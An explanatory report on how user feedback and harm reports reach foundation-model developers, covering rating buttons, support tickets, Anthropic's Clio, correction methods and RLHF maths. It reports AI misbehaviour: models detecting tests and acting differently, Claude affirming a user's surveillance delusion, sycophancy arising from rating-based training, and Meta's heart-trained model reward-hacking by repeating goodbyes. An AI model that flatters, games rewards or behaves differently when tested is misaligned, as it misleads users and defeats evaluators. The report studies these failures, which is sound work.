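# Feedback mechanisms for foundation models: how user feedback and harm reports reach developers, governments and international bodies

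## What is a feedback loop for a foundation model?

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and that other organisations then adapt to many different products. Examples include the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a report from Stanford University. They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is unfinished and becomes useful once somebody builds on it. Most of the training is self-supervised, which means that the model learns from tasks generated from the data itself, such as predicting a missing word in a sentence, and nobody has to label examples by hand. The developer never writes down what the model should do in each situation, so both its behaviour and its faults emerge from the training.

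In this report, a feedback loop is the path from a noticed failure to a verified fix. It has seven steps: detection, reporting, triage, diagnosis, correction, verification and sharing. (Machine-learning researchers also use the term for a harmful cycle in which a model's outputs change how people behave, and that behaviour then enters the next model's training data.) Companies routinely fix reported faults in ordinary software, but this is harder with foundation models because the person who notices a failure and the organisation that can change the model have often never dealt with each other.

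### From developer to user

In a hypothetical case, a shop that sells household goods wants a chatbot on its website. It pays a developer for access to a model rather than training its own. The chatbot sends each customer's question to the developer's servers, which return an answer. The shop is the deployer, and its customers are the users. The shop writes standing instructions for the model ("be friendly, suggest products that go well together"), connects the chatbot to its product pages so that the model receives relevant text with each question, and adds a filter against swearing.

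Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use a customer-service chatbot for the same purpose. Their chain has one more link: one organisation provides the model, a second hosts it, a third adds guardrails and specialist knowledge, and the user's own history and settings shape the answers further. Each party typically sees and controls only the parts it manages, and usually nobody sees the whole chain. Publishing the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) lets outsiders examine the model, but the shop's instructions, filters and product data stay hidden.

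The same model may also power a pharmacy's help page, a school's homework tool and a bank's phone line. Bommasani and colleagues stress that every product built on a model inherits its flaws. Products can inherit improvements too, so a repair by the developer can protect the users of all of them, while a repair by the shop protects the shop's customers. It therefore matters a great deal whether a complaint reaches the developer.

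### Why testing before release misses failures

Developers catch many problems by testing their models before release, but *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons why this is not enough. The paper, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Most tests take place under controlled conditions, and a model can give different answers to the same question. Researchers have also observed some models detecting that they were being tested, and those models may behave differently in ordinary use.

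Tests miss some failures simply because they cover too few conversations. If a bad answer turns up once in 100,000 conversations, a test of 10,000 will miss it about nine times in ten, even if the test questions perfectly resemble real ones. A product with a million conversations a day will produce that answer about ten times a day. When Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021) released a set of safety checks for chatbots in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, they acknowledged that such checks can show that particular errors are present but cannot prove that no errors exist.

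The test questions will not perfectly match real ones, because people use a general-purpose model in ways its developer never thought of, and some attack it on purpose.

Other failures appear only when the model interacts with other software. Neumann and Singh describe a hypothetical workplace support chatbot to which an employee writes that he feels overwhelmed. A database supplies his recent messages about deadlines and late nights. A separate service classifies the case as a mental health crisis, the model writes a therapeutic reply, and a moment of stress is recorded in a formal report. Testing the model alone would not reveal the problem, because the model responded sensibly to the input it received.

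Some harms emerge slowly or are spread across many conversations. Dinan and colleagues warned that the consequences of releasing a model may not appear for years. If a chatbot gives one group of customers slightly worse advice than another, no single conversation looks like a failure, and only someone who compares thousands of them will see the difference. Commercial pressure makes all of this worse. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) lists the incentive to release quickly among the reasons for auditing systems for as long as they are in use.

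Early testing is still useful. Rao and colleagues want the tests to include what monitors find once a model is in use, so that the next model is tested on the questions the last one failed.

### Incidents, near misses and flaws

In the shop example, a customer asks the chatbot whether she can use the bleach-based toilet cleaner together with the limescale remover for a deeper clean, and the chatbot recommends doing so. The limescale remover is an acid, and acid mixed with bleach gives off chlorine gas.

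If she follows the advice and spends the evening in hospital, that is an *incident*, an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. If she smells something odd, opens the window and leaves the room in time, it is a *near miss*, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The *flaw* is the underlying weakness, in this case the chatbot's tendency to recommend this pair when a customer asks in this way, and it exists before anyone asks. Rao and colleagues define a flaw in a similarly broad way, as a condition in a system that leads to undesirable effects or breaches of policy.

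Definitions of an incident vary. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases, includes events that nearly caused harm, whereas the definitions used by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the EU's AI Act start from harm that has happened. Counting methods can differ too. Suppose the chatbot gives the bleach advice to 400 customers, 30 try it and two are hurt. Although there is only one flaw, different databases might record two incidents or one incident with two victims, and anywhere from zero to 398 near misses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) treats how to count incidents as an unsolved problem, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons between totals from different databases.

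Near misses deserve more attention than they get, because they provide much of the same information as accidents without the injuries. Mature high-risk industries systematically collect reports of them, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing so in AI.

### One bad answer, seven steps

*Detection* comes first, and the automatic defences probably fail here. Sidhu and colleagues describe how AI companies layer these defences: fast filters screen questions and answers as they pass, slower ones re-examine whatever the fast ones flagged, and periodic reviews search the stored logs. The bleach answer is polite, on topic and free of forbidden words, so the customer has to notice the problem. People report many incidents even where monitoring is good. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported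 38.3% of incidents. The human share is plausibly higher for fluent bad advice, which lacks the technical signals that can trigger an alarm in a cloud service.

Next she has to tell someone (*reporting*). She might press a thumbs-down button, phone the shop, or do nothing. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) gives two reasons why people don't report: the form is too much trouble, or they do not know it exists. A useful report contains the exact question and answer, the time, and what happened afterwards, but a thumbs-down contains almost none of this.

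*Triage* means sorting reports by urgency and deciding who handles each one. Her message arrives in an inbox full of complaints about late parcels. Somebody has to recognise that it involves an injury, rule out a false alarm and send it to a person who understands the chatbot. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the AI industry has no standard way to classify incidents, so a report the shop marks as critical may reach the developer as an ordinary support ticket.

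The next step is *diagnosis*. The model may handle household chemistry badly. The shop's instruction to suggest products that go well together may have pushed it into a recommendation, or the software may have fetched both product pages without their safety warnings. The cause could easily be a combination, in which the model would warn the customer if it had either neutral instructions or the safety text, and fails only when it has neither. Testing this means rerunning the question and changing one piece at a time. That requires records of the model version, the instructions in force and the text that the software fetched. Here, the shop has some of those records and the developer has others.

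*Correction* can come from the shop or the developer. The shop can act within hours by rewriting its instructions, adding the missing warning or blocking questions about mixing products. The developer can train the model further or adjust its own filters, which usually takes longer but reaches many more people. Ideally, the shop acts first and the developer follows.

To *verify* the repair, someone should repeat the original question, reword it, try other dangerous pairs, and also ask harmless questions, in case the chatbot now refuses to discuss cleaning at all. Reliability engineers call the formal version of this whole procedure FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) describes how engineers can keep a running count over time, N(t), of failures that interrupt the system's work, and record what else changed, such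 as the model version, the tools or the way the system's components are connected. They can then check whether the count rises more slowly after the repair, allowing for those other changes. If the developer moved the shop to a new model version in the same week, a drop in failures may have nothing to do with the shop's repair.

This step can be automated by having a second model grade the answers and sending its assessments straight back for revision. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports experiments in which many of the automated judge's criticisms were mistaken and the system acted on them automatically. The results could end up worse than with no intervention, and the harm seemed to grow with the degree of automation. The paper recommends checking repairs against a source outside the loop. For the shop, that could be the manufacturer's safety sheet or a chemist.

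The last step is *sharing*. Other deployers of the same model need to know about the problem, and so do rival developers, whose models may well have the same weakness. In practice, the steps don't always happen in this order. A sensible shop, for example, switches the chatbot off before anyone has diagnosed the problem.

### The gap between deployer and developer

The loop can break at any of these steps, but one break is specific to foundation models and happens when a business fixes its own product without telling the model's developer. The shop apologises, rewrites its chatbot's instructions and closes the ticket. The developer never hears about the problem, and the pharmacy's chatbot keeps recommending the same mixture.

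Bommasani and colleagues described this in 2021, in a passage on recourse for people harmed by a system. They wrote that even when users complain to the company behind an application, "mechanisms are not in place to even communicate these harms to foundation model providers". They saw that information has to move in both directions. Harmed people get redress only if feedback and accountability reach the developer, and the developer can learn whether its repair worked only from observations of the products built on its model. They called for norms for passing complaints upstream and assigning responsibility, and suggested borrowing from other industries with layers of suppliers.

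A deployer may not report a failure for several reasons. It may not know who was at fault. *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) says that discrimination may result from the model, the deployer's changes or the way people used the product, and that the developer and deployer can blame each other while the cause is unclear. The user's conversation may also contain personal data that the deployer cannot lawfully pass on. Or the deployer may not know where to report the failure. One participant in the NIST workshops knew of no clear place to report a model's behaviour, as opposed to a conventional security vulnerability.

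The developer lacks some information that it cannot easily collect alone. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) divides the information needed after release into three kinds: how companies integrate and use the model, how people use each application, and what impacts and incidents follow. A developer's own records mostly concern the first. The deployer is best placed to observe the second, and reports of harm often come first from the person harmed, a doctor or a journalist.

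The best public measure of whether the gap has closed since 2021 is indirect. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, and its first edition, in 2023, found all ten companies opaque about their feedback mechanisms. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen from 58 to 40 in a year, and that the use and impact of released models were among the most opaque topics. The fall should be read with caution, because the 2025 edition rewrote many of the indicators and scored a different set of companies. The index also measures only what developers publish, so a developer with an excellent private channel for its large customers could still score badly. It is perhaps more telling that experts at the 2025 NIST workshops were still asking what people should report up the chain,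 what they should report down it, and how.

Existing legal duties do more to move information from a model's developer to the people it affects than to move it back. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces the information that the EU's AI Act requires when, say, a bank builds a hiring tool on another company's model. The developer must document the model for the bank, the bank must give instructions to the personnel department that runs the tool, and the department must be able to explain its decisions to applicants. These duties all pass information down the chain, and an applicant who spots a fault is at the opposite end from the developer.

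### What firms, states and international bodies can each do

Only the developer can change the model. A regulator can demand a repair, but it has neither the staff nor the access to carry one out. Once a model's weights are published, even the developer cannot alter the copies that others already hold, though it can issue a better version.

Firms are much less reliable at telling outsiders what went wrong. Participants in the NIST workshops complained that companies have little incentive to report incidents and treat much of the relevant information as proprietary. Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure on many of the topics where it is weakest. A state can compel disclosure, and the EU and California already require reports of certain serious incidents. A state can also combine reports from firms that do not talk to each other, and notice that the shop, the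 pharmacy and a cleaning company all had the same trouble with the same model.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for such a system on the grounds that even perfectly designed safety policies will not prevent every serious harm. It adds that agencies may already have the authority to act. For example, an agency that regulates the labels on cleaning products does not need an AI law to investigate a chatbot that contradicts them. Where no agency has the authority, legislators can see the gap from the harm reports.

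A government's authority ends at its border, but a popular model is sold in dozens of countries. International bodies mostly cannot order a company to do anything, but they can get countries to record the same facts in the same form, which is the purpose of the OECD's common reporting framework. They can also pass a warning from the country where a failure first appeared to the others where the model is in use. They depend entirely on the reports that reach them, so they cannot pass on a warning if the business that received the complaint closed it and told nobody.

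## How do ratings and complaints reach the developer?

If a customer gets bad advice from a shop's chatbot and complains, the complaint goes to the shop rather than to the developer of the underlying model. People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini directly can send the developer their opinion of an answer with one click, because the developer runs the chatbot. Developers also receive written reports, support tickets and complaints from the businesses that build on their models, and they use software to search conversations for problems nobody has reported. All of these channels have large gaps, and serious harm is among the easiest things to miss.

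### Thumbs up and thumbs down

Most chatbots put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down next to each answer. Many then offer a short list of reasons to tick and a box for comments. Voting takes almost no effort and votes are easy to count, so a developer with millions of users can quickly notice that a new version of its model irritates people more than the old one. But the developer can't tell from the vote alone what went wrong. A thumbs-down on an answer about bleach could mean that the advice was dangerous or that it was too long.

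Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) surveyed 526 ChatGPT users in May 2023 for *Constraining Participation*. Of these, 76% had used the thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons and 29% had written a comment. These figures don't show how many users in general give feedback, because the researchers sought out people who had given it, and most of those they found were under 35. Among the 152 who had written comments, the leading motive was to contribute to the development of AI, and voicing a social or ethical concern came last among the listed motives. Only 17 of the 152 had heard back from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Another 78 respondents explained why they had never used the feedback features. The most common reason, given by 27 of them, was that they did not know the features existed.

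Cooper and Zafiroglu also point out that ChatGPT users could not change their feedback after sending it, and that nobody can rate an answer without first using the chatbot. Ratings can therefore miss harm that comes later or falls on somebody else. If a woman gives a thumbs-up to medical advice that makes her ill days later, the developer still has her positive rating. A man whom a chatbot falsely describes to other people as a criminal can't rate those answers, because they appear only in other people's chats.

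### What people do when the problem is serious

Few researchers have studied whether feedback forms work for reporting problems more serious than a poor answer. Frik, Bernd and colleagues worked with the online marketplace eBay to study this in three stages in *Designing the Future of User Feedback for Generative AI* (2026).

The researchers first inspected 40 products with generative AI features, most of them very popular, and found that 8 had no feedback mechanism. The other 32 included dedicated chatbots such as ChatGPT and Gemini, shopping assistants, search engines and six of eBay's own features. Next, 24 eBay employees, including designers, engineers, legal experts and product managers, evaluated 12 products, each scoring three of them on 11 criteria, such as how easily a user can find the feedback button. Finally, the researchers built a prototype feedback form and tested it in one-hour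 video interviews with 13 eBay buyers and sellers in the US. Each participant watched a clip of an eBay AI feature, imagined that it had gone wrong in a particular way, such as giving an offensive answer, and showed the interviewer how they would tell eBay.

Participants who imagined an unhelpful or irrelevant answer easily chose the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. When the problem seemed more serious, such as a potentially harmful answer, some skipped them, especially if they saw the buttons as a simple vote, and searched the menus for a way to report the problem or contact customer support. Some wanted to tell the chatbot itself, but that complaint would reach a human only if someone later read the conversation.

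This is weak evidence of how people behave after real harm, because the participants were few, all were eBay users aged 36 to 70, and none had been harmed. The explanation is still plausible, since people use a thumbs-down for things like a video they dislike, and it seems an odd response to an injury.

Users who click thumbs up or thumbs down may find that the feedback form has no option for the problem they had. Frik and colleagues found that the lists of reasons always covered the quality of the answer, such as its relevance, accuracy and tone, but only sometimes harm, bias or offensive content. Some products hid those options a level further down. Users who see no such option may conclude that the company does not want to hear about harm. A team that counts ticked boxes may also wrongly conclude that users have no complaints about bias, when the form had no box for it.

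Harm categories on a feedback form are hard to word clearly. Several participants were unsure how "stereotyping or bias" could apply to a feature that writes product descriptions, and most took "unsafe" to mean physical danger, so they did not think of harassment. Frik and colleagues recommend merging the categories into "offensive or biased" and "inappropriate or harmful". That should make the choice easier for users, but whoever sorts the reports will have to read the comments to distinguish insults from physical dangers. The researchers also recommend a separate "report a problem" option in the menu, because a flag beside the thumbs confused people. They advise companies to keep the harm categories even if users rarely tick them.

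Most of the products the researchers examined did not explain what happens to feedback after the user sends it. In particular, users could not find out whether the company that built the underlying model would see it.

eBay had a large part in this study. A grant from the company supported two of the four authors, and the other two are its employees. eBay also reviewed the manuscript and made edits to protect confidential information, and it plans to base a new feedback form on the prototype. The outside researchers led the design of the study and ran the user tests themselves. The findings about missing buttons and missing categories are the least vulnerable to bias, because anyone can open the same products and check. The participants' kind words about the prototype deserve more caution.

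### Support tickets and deployers' complaints

A business that pays for a model can usually complain to a support desk. The complaint becomes a ticket, which has an owner and stays open until somebody closes it, so it is much harder to ignore than a thumbs-down. The best data on such tickets come from Microsoft, which sells other businesses access to OpenAI's GPT models through its cloud. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), several of whom work at Microsoft, analysed the company's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024.

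In this study, people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents, compared with 13.7% in Microsoft's other cloud services. These people include Microsoft's engineers as well as customers, so the figure does not measure complaints alone, and it does not measure harm. Among the severe incidents that the researchers examined closely, about half were slow or failing services and 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved invalid output, meaning poor or inappropriate answers and content filters that blocked or allowed the wrong things.

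Customers were nevertheless most useful for reporting invalid output, because a nonsensical answer that arrives on time does not set off an alarm. Chen and colleagues give two further reasons for the high share of human reports: nearly half of the services were still in development or preview, and Microsoft had adapted many of its monitors from other kinds of service. Both conditions have probably changed since early 2024.

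Reports from people took longer to resolve than those from automated monitors, but fewer were false alarms (6.6%, compared with 11%). Staff had to pass 14.3% of the human reports to a different team, compared with about 9% of the automated ones. Part of the delay arises because problems are hard to diagnose. When a customer complains about gibberish, the cause may be a fault in the model, a bug in the code or a worn-out graphics chip.

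A ticket can also end without any change to the model. In about 10% of the severe incidents, the remedy came from outside Microsoft's own systems. For example, engineers advised customers to reword their prompts or switch to a more stable model. This solves the problem for those customers, but others can still run into it. Tickets also depend on what the deployer notices and considers worth reporting. The shop will probably open a ticket if its chatbot stops working, but it may not think to report one piece of bad cleaning advice.

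### How serious harms get lost

Suppose that a chatbot has 10 million conversations in a week. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) One conversation in 20 leaves the user mildly dissatisfied, which makes 500,000, and one in 200,000 leads to serious harm, which makes 50. Of the dissatisfied users, 2% press thumbs-down. People who come to harm are five times as likely to report it, but that is still only 10% of them, because many discover the harm later and never go back to the conversation. The developer receives:

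- 500,000 × 0.02 = 10,000 ordinary complaints
- 50 × 0.10 = 5 reports of serious harm

About five of the week's 10,000 reports, or one in 2,000, concern a serious harm. An employee who reads 200 of the reports, chosen at random, has roughly a one in ten chance of seeing any of those five.

If an update to the model doubles the serious harms to 100 a week, the harm reports rise from 5 to 10 and the total rises from 10,005 to 10,010. The number of ordinary complaints would typically vary by about 100 from week to week by chance, so someone watching only the total would not notice that serious harms had doubled.

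Sorting the reports by machine helps a great deal if they include a comment or the conversation itself. If the software catches four of the five harm reports and wrongly flags 1% of the ordinary complaints, staff have 104 reports to read, four of them real, which one person can do in a day. But the software cannot detect harm to the 45 people who never reported it, and the developer cannot estimate the 50 harms from five reports unless it knows what share of harmed users report. A better reporting route could raise that share. If it rose from 10% to 30%, the developer would receive 15 reports a week and learn of some faults much sooner.

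### Searching conversations for trouble

Many developers also look for prohibited content without waiting for user reports. They run *classifiers*, models that score messages or whole conversations for signs of such content. A classifier can check every conversation, including those whose users would never complain, but its designers have to decide in advance what it should look for. It also misses some prohibited content and flags some permitted content, and a developer that relies on it alone has no easy way to discover these mistakes.

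Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built a system called Clio partly to find such mistakes. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating what the user wanted, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries have similar numbers, and groups them into clusters.
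3. Clio discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining cluster, and another check removes any description that still contains private information.
5. Clio arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, from broad subjects down to narrow ones, which staff can browse without reading the conversations.

The researchers tested Clio on nearly 20,000 artificial conversations whose subjects they knew, and it recovered the categories with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

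Tamkin and colleagues checked the classifiers by having a model score how worrying each conversation was, then comparing the scores with the classifiers' decisions, cluster by cluster. The two mostly agreed (correlation 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had wrongly flagged Dungeons & Dragons players discussing how much damage a monster could do, as well as people who wanted help with their CVs, perhaps because a CV is full of personal details. The classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when the user asked for a translation of it, and they flagged only 31% of the conversations in a cluster about unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes. These results depend on treating the model's scores as correct, so any errors it shares with the classifiers would go undetected.

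Clio can also find patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a spam operation, and the company removed them.

Tamkin and colleagues state that Clio is not useful for finding rare patterns, such as a single case of extreme misuse. If the 50 harmed users in the invented example had asked about 50 different things, Clio would group each conversation with thousands of harmless ones on the same subject. For safety investigations, Anthropic switches off the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results to individual accounts. Small clusters then become visible, but someone still has to recognise one as a problem.

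Clio's coverage of deployers is also incomplete. The published results exclude all business customers, including those who connect their own products to Claude. Safety investigations cover some of that traffic, but not from certain customers whose contracts forbid Anthropic to retain their data. So whether anyone at the developer could find the shop's bleach conversation would depend on the shop's contract.

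The privacy protection is not mathematically guaranteed. Anthropic's researchers found no private information in the clusters from a trial on 5,000 conversations, but they acknowledge that several safeguards could fail together. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) examines how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries. This risk matters for reporting because the conversations most important for safety, those about illness, abuse or suicide, are often the ones users would least want exposed.

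### Harm that users rate highly

Anthropic researchers later combined Clio's clustering with classifiers for a harm that few users would report. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for ones that could distort users' beliefs or lead users to hand over their moral judgments and personal decisions to the chatbot. A small model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe".

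The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, for example when Claude confirmed a user's conviction that the secret services were following them. This risk appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume the researchers assume for illustration, that would be 76,000 a day.

The developer would not have found these users through ratings. In a separate set of conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of this kind received a thumbs-up more often than average. Most users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief and acted on it went on believing it. People do not complain about an answer they still think is right, so a developer that looked only at thumbs-down votes would count many of these conversations as successes.

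The study measures the potential for harm, and the researchers could rarely see what happened afterwards. They examined each conversation on its own, so they would miss a user who regretted the advice a month later. The models' ratings are also fairly rough. The larger model came within one level of the human rating in over 95% of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so this is a lenient test. The method works only for problems someone has already defined, but it can quantify a rare one without waiting for complaints, which neither user ratings nor Clio's clusters can do alone.

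### What developers disclose about feedback

Outsiders see very little of this process. Wan and colleagues' 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a rough guide to which companies are most open, found that those selling mainly to other businesses disclose considerably more than those serving consumers. IBM scored 95 out of 100, while Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were in a middle group that averaged 36. Those four run some of the most popular chatbots, so they presumably receive far more ratings and complaints from the public than IBM does. But the scores cover everything from training data to energy use, so a low total does not prove that a company is secretive about feedback.

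Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation that brings together AI companies, researchers and civil-society groups, has looked at feedback more directly. In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, it asks companies to publish how users can submit feedback, what kinds of feedback arrive and how the company uses them. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) then assessed 13 providers, drawing on more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. It rated progress on sharing user feedback as "moderate", both for the leading companies and for the rest. (The report's web page gives two conflicting ratings for a different practice, the sharing of usage information, but its ratings for feedback agree.)

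"Moderate" describes the progress companies made between 2025 and 2026, so a company could earn that label and still publish little. The report also finds that providers prioritize collecting feedback on security risks over broader safety concerns, and that some voluntarily report security incidents but often overlook wider harms to users and society. A researcher who finds a way to steal data from a chatbot may earn a reward through a bug bounty. Partnership on AI concludes that the public still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are. Publishing the number of complaints would not be enough to show this, because outsiders would also need to know how many harmed users never complain, which developers may not know either.

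## How does user feedback change a model, and when does it make the model worse?

A developer that agrees with a complaint still has to decide what to change, and the quickest fixes don't change the model. Some developers also train models directly on user ratings, so that the models learn to give answers people like. This can improve a model, but because people often like flattery, it can also teach the model to flatter them.

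### Five kinds of correction

From the fastest to the slowest, a developer can:

1. Rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation. This takes hours at most, but the model keeps its underlying tendencies and may not follow the new instruction every time.
2. Add a filter that blocks certain questions or answers, or a router that sends them to a more suitable model. Either one helps only when it recognises the problem.
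3. Roll back to an earlier version. Users lose everything else the update brought, and the rollback only helps if the earlier version did not have the same fault.
4. Write a new evaluation, a set of test questions that every future version has to pass. This does nothing for people using the current model, but it can stop the fault from returning unnoticed.
5. Retrain the model, which usually takes weeks or longer. This changes its underlying tendencies, but it may also change things that nobody complained about.

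OpenAI combined several of these in autumn 2025 to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. On 2 September, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced a router that would send sensitive conversations to reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. The company was testing it by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system switches models for individual messages and that ChatGPT will name the active model when asked (quoted in Willison, 2025). A retrained model followed on 3 October.

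The order is only a rough guide. OpenAI's router took weeks to appear, whereas Cursor, which makes a code editor, can update its coding model, Composer, in about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company collects users' reactions, updates the model, tests it and releases the new version in that time.

### From a vote to a changed model

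Developers usually train models on people's judgments through *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which starts with collecting those judgments. Paid annotators typically choose the better of two answers to the same question, while users mostly vote a single answer up or down.

The developer then trains a *reward model*, a separate model that predicts these judgments and gives each answer a score, r. For pairs of answers, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

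$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If the reward model gives answers A and B equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a person will prefer A. If A scores one point more than B, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match people's choices as closely as possible. Votes rate one answer at a time, so a reward model trained on them predicts the chance that an answer will get a thumbs-up. The developer can use either kind of reward model to score answers that nobody has rated.

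This score then joins other reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists the questions the company considers when it chooses them, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it. A simple way to combine the signals is a weighted sum:

$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

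Finally, the model writes many answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point, since a model that chases the score without limit can drift into nonsense. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the goal as:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\right)$$

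Here π gives the probability of each answer from the trained model, and π_base gives the same for the starting model. E[R] is the average score, and KL measures how far the two sets of probabilities have moved apart. The number β sets the pressure: the larger it is, the weaker the penalty. If training works perfectly, the probability of an answer y to a question x becomes:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\beta R(x,y)}$$

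So training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

### When flattery wins

Suppose that a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the developer scores two possible replies on two signals. (The numbers are invented.)

| Reply | Main signal | User signal |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Let w be the weight on the user signal, and 1 − w the weight on the main signal. The combined scores are:

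- Honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w
- Flattering: 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The scores are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so the flattering reply wins once w exceeds 0.375, even though the main signal still scores the honest reply higher. The developer has given users' opinions somewhat more weight without anyone deciding that flattery is good.

The threshold also depends on how clearly each signal separates the two replies. If the main signal scored the flattering reply 0.2 instead of 0.5, the threshold would rise to about 0.55. A developer can therefore protect honesty by making the main signal better at detecting flattery, as well as by giving less weight to user feedback.

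Near the threshold, a small change in the weight w can greatly change how often the trained model flatters. If the starting model gives each reply half the time and β is 50, then at a w of 0.30 the honest reply scores 0.68, the flattering one scores 0.62, and the trained model flatters about 5% of the time. At a w of 0.45 the scores swap, and it flatters about 95% of the time. If β were 10, the same change in w would raise flattery only from about 35% to 65%.

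*Sycophancy* is the tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. Shapira and colleagues prove that, in the idealised training described above, sycophancy increases exactly when the starting model's answers that agree with a user's false belief have a higher average value of e^(βR) than those that correct it. Under light training, this means that agreeing answers score higher on average. Under heavy training, a few agreeing answers with extremely high scores can be enough, even if correcting answers score higher on average. A starting model that almost never agrees with the false belief is largely safe, because training has little agreement to amplify.

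Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above a correction. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken belief, such as a suggested wrong answer. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. For those questions, picking the highest-scoring of several answers led to more agreement as the number of answers grew. For the rest it led to less, so the same reward model can make a chatbot more sycophantic on some questions and more truthful on others.

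The researchers suspect that training is more likely to produce sycophancy when the person who asks the question also judges the answer, because someone who holds a false belief will tend to reward agreement with it. They have not tested this, but anyone who presses a thumbs-up button is judging an answer to their own question. They also propose subtracting a penalty from an answer's score when it agrees with a false belief, and calculate the smallest penalty that would stop sycophancy from rising. To apply the penalty, a developer needs software that can reliably distinguish agreement from tact. The researchers did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy.

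### Experiments with real users

Users of Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, can press and hold an answer to leave a heart, and Meta tested training on these reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict the hearts, then trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. The researchers randomly assigned each user to one version, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

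| Version | Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The "bye" column shows *reward hacking*, where a model raises its score without doing what the score was supposed to measure. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The aggressive version learned to say goodbye repeatedly, even to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also took on a more cheerful tone and asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

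The aggressive version's 28% gain amounts to only roughly 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers, because about one answer in 1,000 receives a heart. Han and colleagues write in their introduction that the gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% fall in the helpfulness score and a lower safety score. The 9.7% gain is also statistically fragile, because they treated every prompt as independent even though one person can send many.

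Hearts work much better for predicting how users will respond to an update. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts after release. Meta could therefore use the score to block an update that users would like less. The researchers warn against relying on the score alone, because it mostly measures a positive tone. Justified refusals also tend to score lower, since people seldom leave a heart when a chatbot refuses a request.

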